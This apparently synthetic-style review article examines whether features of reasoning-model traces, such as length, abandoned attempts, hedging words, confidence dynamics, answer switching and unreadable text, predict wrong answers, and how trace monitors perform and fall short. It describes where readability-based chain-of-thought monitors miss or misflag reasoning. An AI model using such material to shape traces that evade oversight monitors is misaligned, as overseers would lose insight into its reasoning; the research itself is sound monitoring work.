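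Althoubi's results count against the conclusion by Devic's team that reasoning training creates the link between length and correctness. On MATH-500, length predicted correctness with an AUROC between 0.838 and 0.929 in all eight models he tested, two of which were Qwen3 models with their reasoning mode switched off. The average was 0.872 for models writing reasoning traces and 0.878 for the others. The highest AUROC came from Google's Gemma-3-27B, which had no reasoning training.

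Cut-off runs explain little of the link between trace length and wrong answers. For Qwen3-32B on MATH-500, they make up at most 9% of the wrong answers. Even if all of them were wrong and ranked as longest, removing them would lower the AUROC only from 0.865 to about 0.85.

Althoubi attributes the disagreement to the form of the questions. Length had an AUROC of 0.757 to 0.965 on open-answer mathematics, with the highest score on AMC, but only 0.521 to 0.798 on multiple choice. Mathematics problems vary widely in how much working they need, so length is more informative there. Most of Devic's questions probably vary less. These results show that length can work as a signal without reasoning training, though such training may still strengthen the signal on knowledge questions.

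Length also transferred worse than the other signals Althoubi compared. Its AUROC fell by 0.079 to 0.220 between MATH-500 and the other four tests combined. Two of those four are multiple choice, so the drop may reflect the format of the questions more than their unfamiliarity. Either way, an operator cannot assume that a length threshold chosen on one kind of task will work on another. *SELFDOUBT*, which proposes a different signal, also calls trace length inconsistent across models.

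Counting words of doubt such as "maybe" and "wait" may mostly measure length. For Qwen3-8B on MATH-500, the count had an AUROC of 0.807, but after Althoubi removed the part that length could predict, it fell to 0.474, slightly worse than guessing. Devic and colleagues suggest instead that length works because long traces contain many points where the model could have continued in very different ways, and words like "maybe" mark those points. Length and the count are so closely correlated that we can't tell from the correlation which explanation is right.

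### The longest traces in different models

An average can hide what happens at the extremes. In *How Much Thinking is Enough?*, Zhai, Yan and colleagues (2026) collected 450 responses from each of four models to 150 MATH-500 problems, then divided each model's responses by length into ten equal groups. The last column of this table shows the recall, calculated from their figures, when a response in the longest group counts as a warning sign.

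| Model | Accuracy, shortest tenth | Accuracy, best tenth | Accuracy, longest tenth | Errors found in the longest tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | 80% | 93% | 44% | 27% |
| R1-distilled Qwen, 7B | 84% | 91% | 24% | 26% |
| QwQ-32B | 84% | 93% | 73% | 12% |
| Qwen3-30B, thinking version | 93% | 100% | 84% | 8% |

R1's accuracy rises from the shortest traces to those of moderate length, then falls steeply. Marjanović and colleagues also reported inverted-U curves for R1. A very short trace can therefore also be a mild warning, which a single upper threshold on length would miss.

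For Qwen3, 16% of the longest traces were wrong, compared with 19% of all its traces, so flagging the longest would catch slightly fewer wrong answers than flagging the same number at random. Zhai's team describes this model as having essentially no link between length and accuracy. However, accuracy fell from 93–100% in the two shortest groups to 69% in the ninth, before rising again in the tenth.

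The contrast between R1 and Qwen3 may come partly from cut-off runs. The team states a limit of 8,192 tokens for all models, but Qwen3's group of longest traces averages 8,898 words, so a higher limit probably applied to that model. The corresponding groups for R1 and its 7-billion-parameter student average 4,525 and 4,727 words. Mathematical text often uses well over one token per word, so many of those traces may have hit the limit before reaching an answer. A fairer comparison would exclude unfinished runs or give every model the same token limit.

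Longer traces can also go with better answers. In *Can Large Language Models Infer Causal Relationships from Real-World Text?* (2025), models had to read a text and list the causal links in it. The researchers scored each list by F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and rewards both finding the true links and leaving out false ones. Claude Opus 4.5 averaged 0.50 on the quarter of cases where its traces were shortest and 0.58 on the quarter where they were longest.

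Those averages were highly uncertain, and only Kimi K2 and R1 showed a statistically significant correlation between length and score, below 0.2 in both cases. The result is still a reason to be cautious about treating length as a warning sign. Working through the text thoroughly may improve a model's score on a task that requires a complete list, but further work on a mathematics problem with one answer doesn't help once the answer is right.

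### Why wrong answers tend to be longer

Hard questions could explain the whole correlation, because they need more working and cause more errors. A model might also get stuck on a question it could have answered and write more as it tries to recover. Or the extra text might itself cause errors, for instance if the model finds the right answer and then abandons it. Length can help someone choose which answers to check under any of these explanations, but deciding whether to cut traces short requires knowing whether the extra text does harm.

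Differences in question difficulty alone can make trace length a predictor of wrong answers. Suppose half the questions are easy, and the model uses 1,000 tokens on each and gets 5% wrong. The other half are hard, and it uses 10,000 tokens on each and gets 50% wrong. Within either group, length can't help predict which answers are wrong, because every trace is the same length. But across all the questions, length predicts wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.78.

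Comparing responses to the same question removes the effect of difficulty. In *ShorterBetter*, Yi, Wang and Li (2025) sampled ten responses to each of 150 mathematics problems from two models distilled from R1. They kept only the problems that a model sometimes got right and sometimes got wrong. On the same problem, wrong responses averaged 5,541 more tokens than right ones for the 1.5-billion-parameter model and 5,910 more for the 7-billion-parameter model. These averages may include runs that looped until they hit the token limit. If such runs were common, the gaps overstate the difference in length between wrong and right traces that finished.

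Sorting questions by estimated difficulty is a weaker test. Devic's team used about 10,000 problems that GPT-4o had graded for difficulty and found that trace length still predicted correctness better than chance within each grade. Oladri and colleagues grouped AIME problems by their position in the contest, where later problems are harder. Among the last five problems of each contest, all 18 finished traces were right and all 41 unfinished ones were wrong. But problems in the same group can differ widely in how hard they are for a particular model. Position explained only 19% of the variation in whether a trace finished, but this is weak evidence against difficulty as the cause because position is a rough measure of difficulty.

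The training algorithm could also link length to error. GRPO, which DeepSeek used for R1, divides each response's contribution by its length, so a longer wrong response gets a smaller penalty per token. Devic's team trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model with GRPO and with a variant that leaves out this division. The average AUROC of length rose from 0.558 before training to 0.585 with GRPO and 0.591 with the variant. The division is evidently not needed for this rise, but such small gains may not explain the much stronger signals in other models.

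### Does the extra text do harm?

Researchers have to change the length of a trace and see whether the answer changes to tell whether long text causes errors or only accompanies them. Zhai and colleagues took only traces that had ended in a right answer, cut them off after each step, and forced the model to answer at once. Across four models and two benchmarks, the model could do without 61–93% of the steps on average. In six of the eight combinations, the first step was enough to get the right answer for at least half of the traces.

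Much of the text in these traces was therefore unnecessary for reaching the answer. In one of Yi and colleagues' examples, the small distilled model had to solve x = √(11 − 2x) + 4. It found the candidates 1 and 5 and correctly rejected 1. It then rechecked its factoring and solved the equation again by another method, which led to the same two candidates.

Zhai's team attributes this idle text to training that rewards only the final answer. In their mathematical model, a problem requires K successful steps, and each attempt at a step succeeds with probability p. They conclude that, without a length penalty, no stopping rule with a finite average length can be optimal. This holds only if the reasoning model cannot detect when it has succeeded. If it could, it would be able to stop with a right answer every time, after K/p attempts on average.

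Their mathematical model also assumes that further text never undoes a success, so it cannot show whether extra text does harm. Their experiment cannot show this either, because it leaves out every trace that ended in a wrong answer. A test for harm would need to cut those traces short as well, count how often stopping earlier would have given the right answer, and compare that count with the number of cases in which later text corrected an early mistake.

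Forcing a model to continue is a more direct test of whether extra reasoning makes its answers worse. Althoubi cites 2025 work by Ghosal and colleagues in which pushing a reasoning model past its natural stopping point made its answers more varied and less accurate. Extra text can therefore do harm, but the text a model writes when forced to continue may differ from a trace that grew long on its own.

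*It's the Problem, Not the Path* (2026) tests whether a trace fails because the question is hard or because the trace started badly. It cuts a trace at some point between 16 and 8,192 tokens and samples four continuations, each with up to 1,024 more tokens of reasoning and 512 for the answer. It then compares their success rate with that of fresh attempts at the same question, which get the same total number of tokens. If continuations from a 4,000-token trace succeeded a quarter of the time and fresh attempts succeeded three-quarters of the time, the existing text would be lowering the chance of success, and starting again would be better. If both rarely succeeded, the question would probably be too hard for the model with that many tokens.

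Training a model to write less is another way to change length, but it changes other things too. Yi's team rewarded right answers and penalised each response for the gap between its length and that of the shortest right answer in its group. On AIME problems, the 7-billion-parameter model's average response fell from 11,382 to 5,288 tokens, and its accuracy rose from 36.7% to 53.3%. Some of that gain may have come from the reward for right answers, or from runs that now finished within the tests' 16,000-token limit.

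Shorter responses were also sometimes worse. On BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of varied reasoning tasks, the same model's accuracy fell from 68.3% to 63.1%. When the team rewarded the model for matching the shortest response in each group, regardless of correctness, training collapsed within 100 steps.

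## Do answer switching, dead ends and unstable confidence say more than length?

The number of abandoned attempts in a trace predicts wrong answers more consistently than the trace's length does, at least among responses to the same question. Length doesn't distinguish one long calculation from ten abandoned attempts, since either may take 20,000 tokens. The evidence for words of doubt and unstable confidence as predictors is weaker, partly because both tend to increase as a trace gets longer.

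### Counting dead ends

Feng, Kempe and colleagues (2025) measured dead ends in *What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?* by turning each trace into a graph. They gave the trace to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with its reasoning mode off, and asked for one node per distinct step. An arrow joins two steps if the second uses something from the first. A new attempt branches off from the step it builds on, not from the dead end before it. Claude also marked each node as a successful step or a failed attempt. The Failed-Step Fraction is the share of all nodes marked as failed.

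Suppose a trace has 20 steps, and the model abandons one approach after four steps and another after two. The fraction of steps in abandoned approaches is 6/20, or 0.3. If the model wrote the same steps in twice as many words, the trace would double in length without changing the fraction.

A "failed" step here is one the model abandons, whether or not it is wrong. As the team points out, a trace can therefore end in a wrong answer with no failed steps. A model that follows a mistaken approach straight to its conclusion scores zero, so the measure doesn't detect the most orderly coherent failures.

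The team tested ten reasoning models on 300 competition mathematics problems and the 198 questions of GPQA-Diamond, with 16 traces per question. To remove the effect of question difficulty, they compared each trace only with the same model's other traces on the same question. Traces with more dead ends than usual were more often wrong for all ten models, in both mathematics and science. Longer traces were also more often wrong, but not for every model. The depth at which the first dead end appeared made little or no difference.

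This comparison leaves out every question that a model got right all 16 times or wrong all 16 times, because those questions don't have both right and wrong answers to compare. It therefore can't show whether dead ends are a sign of failure on questions that a model gets wrong every time.

The team also sampled 64 responses to each question and kept the one with the smallest fraction. On AIME 2025, this raised accuracy by roughly 5–13% over a random choice, and it helped every model. Choosing the shortest response helped most models but not GPT-oss-120B, an open model from OpenAI. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was the weakest of the models at mathematics and did not see the correct answers, so the gains probably don't come from Claude solving the problems itself.

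Picking the best of 64 responses is easier than judging a single one, since the other 63 show what is normal for that question. Someone with one trace would need a fixed threshold, and the models' average fractions, lengths and checking behavior differ too much for one threshold to work for all of them.

### Do dead ends cause the failure?

Feng and colleagues tried removing dead ends from 80 of R1's wrong traces and 160 of GPT-oss-120B's. They cut each trace at the end of a dead end and let the model continue eight times. Then they cut it at the start of the same dead end, removing the failed attempt, and let the model continue again. In a third version, a short summary replaced the failed attempt. The table gives the share of continuations that reached the right answer.

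| Model and dead end | Dead end kept | Replaced by a summary | Removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1, first | 20.9% | 28.1% | 29.4% |
| R1, last | 9.7% | 22.6% | 23.8% |
| GPT-oss-120B, first | 28.1% | 29.5% | 36.4% |
| GPT-oss-120B, last | 16.5% | 25.2% | 27.3% |

Removing the failed attempt helped in all four rows, by 8 to 14 percentage points. For R1, a summary helped nearly as much as removal, which suggests that the attempt's long text causes most of the harm. For GPT-oss-120B's first dead end, the summary helped little.

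The choice of traces could produce part of this gain. All of them had ended in wrong answers, so their chance of success must have fallen along the way. Cutting such a trace earlier would help on average even if the deleted text were ordinary. But the table suggests that the fall is concentrated in the dead ends. Success rates changed little between the end of the first dead end and the start of the last, going from 20.9% to 23.8% for R1 and from 28.1% to 27.3% for GPT-oss-120B. Traces with only one dead end make this comparison less clear, because they count in both rows. Deleting equally long passages that were not dead ends would be a better test.

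If dead ends lower the chance of success, an operator could treat them as a warning, and could also delete them from the trace and let the model continue.

### Words that go with wrong answers

Drawing a graph requires a second model. Lee, Dai and colleagues (2026) used simple text searches instead in *Know When to Stop*. They looked for six signs: repeated phrases, hedging ("hmm", "not sure"), abandoned approaches ("dead end", "let me try another"), contradiction ("can't be right"), recomputing the same number, and unusual length for the question.

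Nvidia's Nemotron models used the word "alternatively" 4.1 to 4.3 times as often in wrong traces as in right ones. These are raw counts per trace, so length might account for the whole difference. If the word turned up at a constant rate, a trace five times as long would contain it five times as often. On hard problems, the 4-billion-parameter Nemotron tended either to finish in under 2,000 tokens, with 88% accuracy, or to write 10,000 to 25,000 tokens, with 0.6% accuracy.

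To control for length, the team sorted 960 of this model's AIME traces into five groups by word count and compared how often each sign appeared per 100 words. Recomputation still distinguished wrong traces from right ones most clearly. Wrong traces had 14.6 instances per 100 words and right ones 4.9 in the shortest group, compared with 9.9 and 5.2 in the next. The gap persisted in every group except the longest. Contradictions showed a smaller difference. Hedging stayed near 0.5 per 100 words whether the answer was right or wrong. Abandonment, the category that includes "alternatively", occurred less than once in 1,250 words.

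Each length group mixes traces from different problems, though, and problems that involve a lot of arithmetic might lead to both more recomputation and more wrong answers. Lee's result for recomputation is therefore less secure than Feng's result for dead ends, which comes from comparing responses to the same question.

In *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist*, Wang (2026) compared right and wrong traces from six open reasoning models, controlling for question, model and trace length together. The useful warning sign depended on the task. On H-ARC, a set of visual grid puzzles, wrong traces had 0.43 more hedging expressions per 1,000 characters than right ones, but no more repetition, and perhaps slightly less. On Cortes, a test of yes-or-no judgements about relations, the share of repeated five-word phrases was 7.4 percentage points higher in wrong traces, but it was unclear whether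 hedging differed.

Error rates limit what these results can show. Each model made only five to eight errors on Cortes. On H-ARC, R1 failed on 237 of the 298 puzzles with a scored answer and QwQ-32B failed on 380 of 400, so almost any warning would have been right. Hedging tracked failure on H-ARC but not on AIME, and repetition tracked it on Cortes but not on H-ARC, so a monitor that counts such words needs testing on each kind of task before anyone relies on it.

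Training can also make a warning sign less frequent without reducing failures much. Lee and colleagues trained the small Nemotron with a method called DASH, which rewards stretches of a trace that lead to a right interim answer and penalises those that lead to a wrong one. Abandonment was 41% lower than with the same training without DASH (1.07 instances per trace, compared with 1.80), but average accuracy over four mathematics tests was only slightly higher (59.4%, compared with 58.1%).

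Contradictions became 13% more frequent after this training. The team considers most of them productive, because the model noticed an inconsistency and then resolved it. In one geometry problem, the model trained with DASH reached four impossible results, realised it had misread how two circles touched, and got the right answer. The model trained without DASH wrote no contradictions, but it tried one set of numbers after another, abandoned eight attempts and ran out of tokens. Across three of the four tests, the link between contradictions and accuracy was mixed. Both rose on two tests, but on AIME 2025 contradictions rose while accuracy fell from 50.3% to 47.5%. A phrase such as "that can't be right" may mark the point where the model corrects a mistake, so counting it as a warning would sometimes flag good reasoning.

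### Asking for an answer along the way

A model's uncertainty may not show in the text of its trace. *Early Stopping for Large Reasoning Models via Confidence Dynamics* proposes a method, CoDE-Stop, that looks for this uncertainty by interrupting the model. Each time the model writes "Wait", the software prompts it for a final answer and records the average probability the model gives to that answer's tokens as cᵢ, the confidence at step i. The software then discards the answer and lets the reasoning continue.

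A step counts as unstable if

2cᵢ − cᵢ₋₁ < 0.55.

The left side equals cᵢ + (cᵢ − cᵢ₋₁), which is what the next confidence would be if the latest change repeated. The rule therefore catches confidence that is low and not recovering, or moderate but dropping.

The degeneration score is a weighted sum of the unstable steps. When the trace has reached token Tₖ, an unstable step at token Tᵢ adds 1 + ln(Tₖ/Tᵢ) to the score, so earlier steps weigh more. Here is an invented trace, scored at token 8,000.

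| Step | Token | Confidence | 2cᵢ − cᵢ₋₁ | Unstable? | Added to score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 0.60 | none | no | 0 |
| 2 | 1,000 | 0.50 | 0.40 | yes | 1 + ln 8 = 3.08 |
| 3 | 2,000 | 0.70 | 0.90 | no | 0 |
| 4 | 4,000 | 0.60 | 0.50 | yes | 1 + ln 2 = 1.69 |
| 5 | 8,000 | 0.80 | 1.00 | no | 0 |

The score is 4.77, up from 3.39 at step 4. The latest step was stable, so the increase of 1.38 came only from the trace getting longer. CoDE-Stop ends a run when the score reaches a threshold, or when confidence reaches about 0.95 (0.9 to 0.95 in the first steps). With the paper's threshold of 5.3 for Qwen3-4B on AIME, this run would continue. If the next step came at token 12,000 and was also stable, the score would be 5.58 and the run would stop.

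The score therefore depends on length as well as instability. By the team's own approximation, a trace with K evenly spaced steps, a share p of them unstable, has an expected score of about 2pK. A trace with 10 steps, 40% of them unstable, has about the same expected score as one with 40 steps, 10% of them unstable. When the team rescaled the weights to remove the effect of length, the savings almost disappeared.

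For Qwen3-4B on AIME, correct runs averaged about 12,000 tokens and wrong ones more than 25,000, so length alone was a good guide to whether a run was wrong. A simple rule that stopped a run after 40 steps, unless high confidence had stopped it earlier, shortened wrong runs, but CoDE-Stop shortened them further at the same accuracy. Confidence therefore adds some information beyond length, though the paper measures the benefit in tokens saved, not failures caught.

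In one of the highest-scoring disordered traces, the model was looking for the greatest four-digit number that becomes divisible by 7 whichever digit is changed to 1. It correctly found 5694, but then kept checking for a larger one, writing "let me check if there" 239 times before it reached the limit of 32,768 tokens. A monitor should stop this run, but should not conclude that the model had failed to find the number.

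Across four models and four benchmarks, CoDE-Stop cut total tokens, including those used for interim answers, by 19–43%. Average accuracy fell by 1.5 to 5.2 percentage points. Much of the token reduction comes from stopping confident runs, however. Compared with DEER, an earlier method that stops only when confidence is high, CoDE-Stop used 4–9% fewer tokens and was 0.5 to 1.5 points less accurate.

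High confidence was sometimes misleading. On GPQA-Diamond, DEER lowered Qwen3-14B's accuracy from 65.2% to 56.0%, so many of the confident interim answers were wrong and further reasoning would have corrected them. Average confidence also rose over time in runs that ended with a wrong answer, until it was close to the level in runs that ended with a right one. Feng and colleagues saw the same convergence in R1 and Qwen3-8B with a different measure. They cut traces at several points, sampled eight answers at each, and found that the answers agreed closely by the end whether they were right or wrong. A model's confidence at the end of its trace is therefore weak evidence that its answer is right.

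### Uncertainty near the start

If late confidence is uninformative, early confidence might better predict whether an answer is right. In *Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"*, Grünefeld, Højer and colleagues (2026) measured a model's uncertainty at every token in three ways: how widely the model spreads probability over possible tokens, how close the probability of the chosen token is to 50%, and how much that probability would change if the model's parameters changed slightly. They applied each measure to the next token and to the eventual answer, which gave six curves. They described each curve with five numbers: its average in the early, middle and late parts of the trace, its slope, and how closely it follows a straight line. A simple classifier used these 30 numbers, the uncertainty profile, to predict whether the answer was right.

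On GSM8K, a set of primary-school arithmetic problems, the classifier reached an AUROC of 0.727 to 0.807 across five models. With only the first 300 tokens, its best AUROC was 0.801, far above the 0.615 that Oladri and colleagues got at token 50 when predicting which AIME traces would never finish. But GSM8K problems often need only a few hundred tokens, so the first 300 may cover most of the solution.

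The profiles did worse on ProntoQA, a set of logic puzzles with unfamiliar words. They scored 0.799 on the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, but between 0.519 and 0.672 on the other four. All five models were small. The team removed traces that gave no answer, about 10% of those from the two reasoning models, so runaway traces did not inflate the scores. They compared the profiles with other measures based on the model's internal workings but not with trace length, so it remains unclear how much the profiles add beyond length.

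In wrong traces, uncertainty about the next token was higher and usually fell less as the trace went on. Surprisingly, the third measure showed that a small change in the parameters would have affected wrong final answers less than right ones. The team suggests that a wrong answer may lie closer to what the model saw in training. If so, a wrong answer can look well supported even when the steps towards it were uncertain.

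*How Language Models Fail* (Thoria, Jafari and colleagues, 2026) proposes two forms of failure. In a committed failure, the model settles on a wrong path early, and the text after that point only adds noise. In persistent uncertainty, the model never settles, and evidence of failure builds until the end. To tell them apart, the team trained classifiers on token probabilities from the first 128 to 2,048 tokens and compared them with a classifier that used the whole trace. If an early portion predicted failure better than the whole trace, they called the failures committed.

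The paper sorts 23 combinations of model and test this way, 14 as committed and 9 as persistent. It presents the early portion's wins in all 14 committed cases as statistical support. But cases were put in that group because the early portion won, so the result follows from the sorting. The paper also uses the best of several early portions in each case, which would tend to produce some wins by chance.

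The average advantage was also small. The early portion improved the area under the precision–recall curve by 0.013. This measure is roughly the average precision over all levels of recall, and a random signal's score equals the model's error rate. The advantage was clearer in a few cases, such as Google's Gemma 4 31B on programming problems. Early commitment may well be real, but these results are weak evidence that it is common.

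The labels also don't apply to individual traces. GPT-oss-20B's failures counted as "committed" on competition mathematics and "persistent" on arithmetic, but a reader can't use the method to tell which kind a particular trace contains. On GPQA-Diamond, these uncertainty signals scored about 0.42, compared with about 0.78 for agreement among 15 runs.

### Switching between two answers

When a trace includes interim answers, a monitor can track how they change without access to probabilities. Lee and colleagues use the term "answer drift" for a trace that gives the right answer at some point but ends without it. One of their examples is the AIME problem about eight-digit numbers on which OpenThinker3-1.5B looped. The small Nemotron reached the right answer, 279, several times, but each time it went on to check the result or try another approach, and it used up its budget without giving a final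 answer.

Only someone who already knows the correct answer can identify drift. Other users can see that the answer changed, but not whether it improved. A change is a reason to check both answers, but it gives little help in deciding which to trust.

Large commercial models sometimes switch answers in a more extreme way. Anthropic (2026) calls this "answer thrashing" in its system card for Claude Opus 4.6, a document on the model's abilities and safety tests. In one case from training, the model worked out that the answer to a problem was 24 but kept writing 48, switching back and forth between the two. Its reasoning was sound, but training had wrongly rewarded 48, so the instability was a sign of a fault in the training data.

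Anthropic also lists answer thrashing in its system card for Claude Mythos Preview. According to *Answer Thrashing*, a set of notes on that card, the model repeatedly wrote "81.0 mW" for a quantity it had worked out to be 405 or 810. In another case it kept typing the wrong name for a piece of code. The notes report thrashing in about 0.01% of transcripts, a rate around 70% lower than in Opus 4.6. The model usually recovered but occasionally gave up and returned an empty answer.

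If a model errs on 5% of tasks and thrashes on 0.01%, thrashing can flag at most 0.2% of the errors. Since the model usually recovers from thrashing, many of those flags may also be false alarms. Thrashing is probably more useful to developers, who can trace it back to a faulty reward, than to someone deciding whether to accept an answer.

### What a monitor needs to see

Some of these signals are available to anyone who can read the trace, while others require access that only the model's developer has.

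| Signal | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Hedging, repetition, recomputation | The text of the trace |
| Answer switching | The text, if the trace states its interim answers |
| Failed-Step Fraction | The text, and a second model to draw the graph |
| Committed or persistent failure | Probabilities of the likeliest tokens at each step |
| CoDE-Stop's degeneration score | The ability to interrupt the model, and the probabilities of its interim answers |
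| Uncertainty profile | All token probabilities and, for a third of its numbers, the model's parameters |

Thoria and colleagues could get only the 20 most likely tokens at each step from GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, compared with 200 from open models. They left out Claude models, which did not provide token probabilities at the time.

Someone who can read the trace but not the probabilities can also check how much the model's answers vary, provided the model can continue from a partial trace. Feng's team did this by cutting the trace at several points and asking for eight answers at each. This method needs eight short answers per point instead of one, and it has the same weakness as the other confidence signals because the answers tend to agree by the end even when they are wrong.

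## Does unreadable text in a trace mean the reasoning has failed?

Unreadable text sometimes appears alongside wrong answers, but it doesn't always come from a hard question or a failure in the model's reasoning. In the best-documented case, the likely cause was a faulty server. Models can also reach right answers using text that no person could follow.

### One model on two servers

DeepSeek published R1's parameters, so any company can run the model and sell access to it. A researcher who posts as Jozdien ran R1 through one such provider, Targon, for the paper *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought*, and found gibberish in many of R1's traces. One trace included the words "Mom likes y'all base abstracts tot tern a and one". The forum post *R1 CoT illegibility revisited* reports a rerun of the same code with another provider, Novita.

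Both runs used 100 GPQA-Diamond questions without the answer options and took three samples per question. GPT-4o graded each trace for readability, with higher scores meaning less readable text.

| | Targon | Novita |
|---|---|---|
| Average unreadability score | 4.3 | 2.3 |
| Traces scoring 7 or more | 20.3% | 0% |
| Right answers | 36.6% | 40.5% |
| Partly right answers | 23.1% | 30.8% |
| Wrong answers | 40.3% | 28.8% |

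On Targon, gibberish accompanied failure. Of the 60 traces that scored 7 or more, 42 ended in a wrong answer, a precision of 70%. The percentages in the table correspond to 295 graded traces, 119 of them wrong, so the error rate among the other 235 traces was 33%. As a warning sign, a score of 7 or more had a recall of 35% (42 of 119) and falsely flagged 10% of the answers that were at least partly right (18 of 176). On Novita, this threshold would have caught none of the wrong answers, because no trace scored above 5.

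Question difficulty explains part of the link. On the questions whose Targon traces averaged 7 or more, Novita's error rate was 48%, compared with 28.8% overall. But Targon's error rate on those same questions was 78%, and difficulty can't explain the gap between the two runs. Choosing the questions by Targon's worst text may exaggerate the gap somewhat, since it tends to pick questions on which Targon happened to do badly.

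The most likely explanation is that Targon had set up R1 incorrectly, which both garbled the text and led to more wrong answers. It is less likely that the clean traces came from a degraded copy of R1. Jozdien had noticed that the providers with clean traces were the ones labelled as using quantisation, which stores a model's parameters less precisely to save memory. But Targon and Novita both appear to have used the same 8-bit format, and a degraded copy would be unlikely to score higher. DeepSeek no longer offers R1 through its own service, so there is no official version to compare them with. In a reply to the post, Jozdien agreed that bad setups had contaminated the results and that the paper lacked good evidence for some of its claims.

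Someone who sees this kind of gibberish should therefore try the question on another server before concluding that it is too hard for the model. The faulty server's more readable traces may also be unreliable. Targon's error rate on them was 33%, higher than Novita's overall rate, even though they included fewer of the hardest questions.

### Shorthand and drift

A faulty server is less likely to explain strange text from a company's own model. According to the post on R1, OpenAI's o3 typically begins a GPQA trace in odd but legible language, then shifts to words such as "vantage parted illusions". The post's author considers this a different phenomenon from R1's gibberish.

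*Towards a Typology of Strange LLM Chains-of-Thought* (1a3orn, 2025) discusses competing explanations for strange traces. One common suggestion is that training pushes a model to fit more information into fewer tokens. Another is that words can drift from their usual meanings if training rewards only the answer. In either case, text that a person can't read could still be useful to the model.

The blog post *Can LLMs invent a "private language"?* reproduces a passage of jargon and emoji that Anthropic observed in the reasoning of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The passage includes playing cards, arrows, skulls and a long "AAARGH". One fragment, "8♥→CELL-✗-FULL", probably means that the eight of hearts can't move to a spare cell because the cells are full, as in the card game FreeCell. A monitor that judged only readability would flag this passage, even though it may describe the game correctly.

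The evidence for compression is mixed. Abbreviations don't necessarily save tokens, because a common English word is often a single token and an unusual abbreviation may take two. *Some evidence against the idea strange CoT stems from incentives* also reports a small experiment with Qwen models that counts against this explanation.

In the replies to the R1 rerun, one commenter argued that even R1's gibberish has a structure that a reader could learn. Jozdien objected more narrowly that unreadable text might help a model, though less than readable text would. The post's author agreed, and explained that "not helping" meant only that R1 would have done better with a readable trace. The error rates of 78% and 48% support that claim, but they don't show whether R1 would have done worse if its reasoning had stopped where the gibberish began. The author suspects it would have done about as well,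 but did not test this.

Jozdien also pointed to a test in the original paper, with 100 responses to each of 100 questions. Readability barely correlated with correctness overall, although more readable traces did better on some questions and worse on others. If server faults did not distort this result, unreadable text may be a better sign that a question is hard than that a particular attempt at it will fail.

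### How readable are traces usually?

Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, had Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro rate the legibility of traces from five models on difficult tests, including GPQA-Diamond and the AIME. Scores run from 0, for total gibberish, to 4, for text that is easy to follow throughout. A score of 2 means that only some parts make sense. A separate coverage score measures whether the trace contains all the steps a reader would need to reach the answer.

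No trace scored below 2 for legibility. The models' averages ranged from 97.3% to 99.9% of the maximum for legibility, and from 95.3% to 99.4% for coverage. Traces mostly lost legibility marks for being circular or convoluted, though R1 occasionally switched to Chinese. R1's average legibility was 99.2%, which is further evidence that the gibberish on Targon was not typical of the model.

The team rated only traces that ended in a correct answer, because hard problems can leave a model in a confused state that lowers the quality of its trace. A warning for any score below 2 would have raised no false alarms on these traces, but the ratings can't show how many wrong answers it would have caught.

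Ratings also depend on the rubric and the grader. Emmons and colleagues' rubric gives a clear proof in German a legibility score of 0 if the question was in English. The score of the lowest-rated model, Qwen3-235B, fell from 97.3% to 93.6% with Gemini 2.5 Flash as the grader. In the rerun on Novita, GPT-4o marked down the three worst R1 traces for faults such as repetition and hard-to-follow chemical notation, not for gibberish.

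*What counts as illegible reasoning?* describes similar limits of model graders and difficulty reproducing unreadable traces in open models. Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026), in *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, point out that studies define legibility inconsistently. Even readable text may not show which steps mattered. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) found that the text was a fairly good guide to the important steps in wrong responses but a poor one in right responses.

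### Getting an answer from a damaged trace

Researchers can test whether a model depends on readable text by damaging a trace. In *Rethinking Dense Sequential Chains*, Chen, Liao and colleagues (2026) altered finished traces and gave them back to the models that had written them. They added "Thus, the answer is" so the models had to answer at once. The table shows results for GPT-oss-120B on 300 traces from AIME 2025.

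| What the model received | Right answers |
|---|---|
| The original trace | 91.3% |
| Lines in random order | 90.9% |
| All letters removed | 90.0% |
| All letters removed, lines in random order | 83.3% |
| Every occurrence of the right answer hidden | 73.3% |
| All letters and every occurrence of the right answer removed | 58.7% |
| Every token replaced by a random one | 12.5% |
| No trace | 4.0% |
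| All digits hidden | 0% |

Removing the letters makes a trace very hard for a person to follow. In one example, the correct step 9b + 7 = 9(b + 7) − 56 becomes "9+7=9(+7)-56", which looks like a mistake. The model still answered almost as well as it did with the letters present. It could often copy the answer from the trace, but it got more than half of the problems right even when the answer and all the letters were missing.

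The experiment tests only whether a model can extract an answer from reasoning originally written as readable text, so it doesn't show that the model could have solved the problem by writing only the numbers and symbols. But damage that preserves the numbers proved very different from damage that replaces them, and a readability score can miss that difference.

In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) inserted random characters into one step partway through a trace until they made up a third of that step, then let the model continue eight times. The nine reasoning models usually recovered and reached the right answer, though the smallest did worst. Recovery lengthened the traces by 6% for QwQ-32B and 111% for the 1.5-billion-parameter R1-distilled Qwen.

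The test used only problems that all the models had already solved, and it garbled a single step, so it is weak evidence about what happens when most of a trace on a hard problem is gibberish.

A neat trace can be less reliable than one containing nonsense. On mathematics problems, rewriting a partial trace in smoother prose did more harm than adding random characters. The rewriting preserved the content but removed many expressions of doubt, such as "wait" and "let me check". About 15% of sentences in ordinary traces expressed doubt, compared with 7% in the rewritten ones. The reasoning models then continued in the same confident style and were more often wrong. Three of the R1-distilled models also wrote traces about 60% shorter.

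### Training on false or irrelevant traces

In other experiments, researchers damage the traces that a model learns from. In *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2025) trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on 4,618 traces from an early version of QwQ. Its average accuracy on four mathematics tests rose from 56.7% to 66.3%. When they replaced 70% of the digits in the training traces with random ones, which filled the traces with false arithmetic, the model still reached 62.0%. When they randomized every digit, accuracy fell to 2.7%, far below its score before training.

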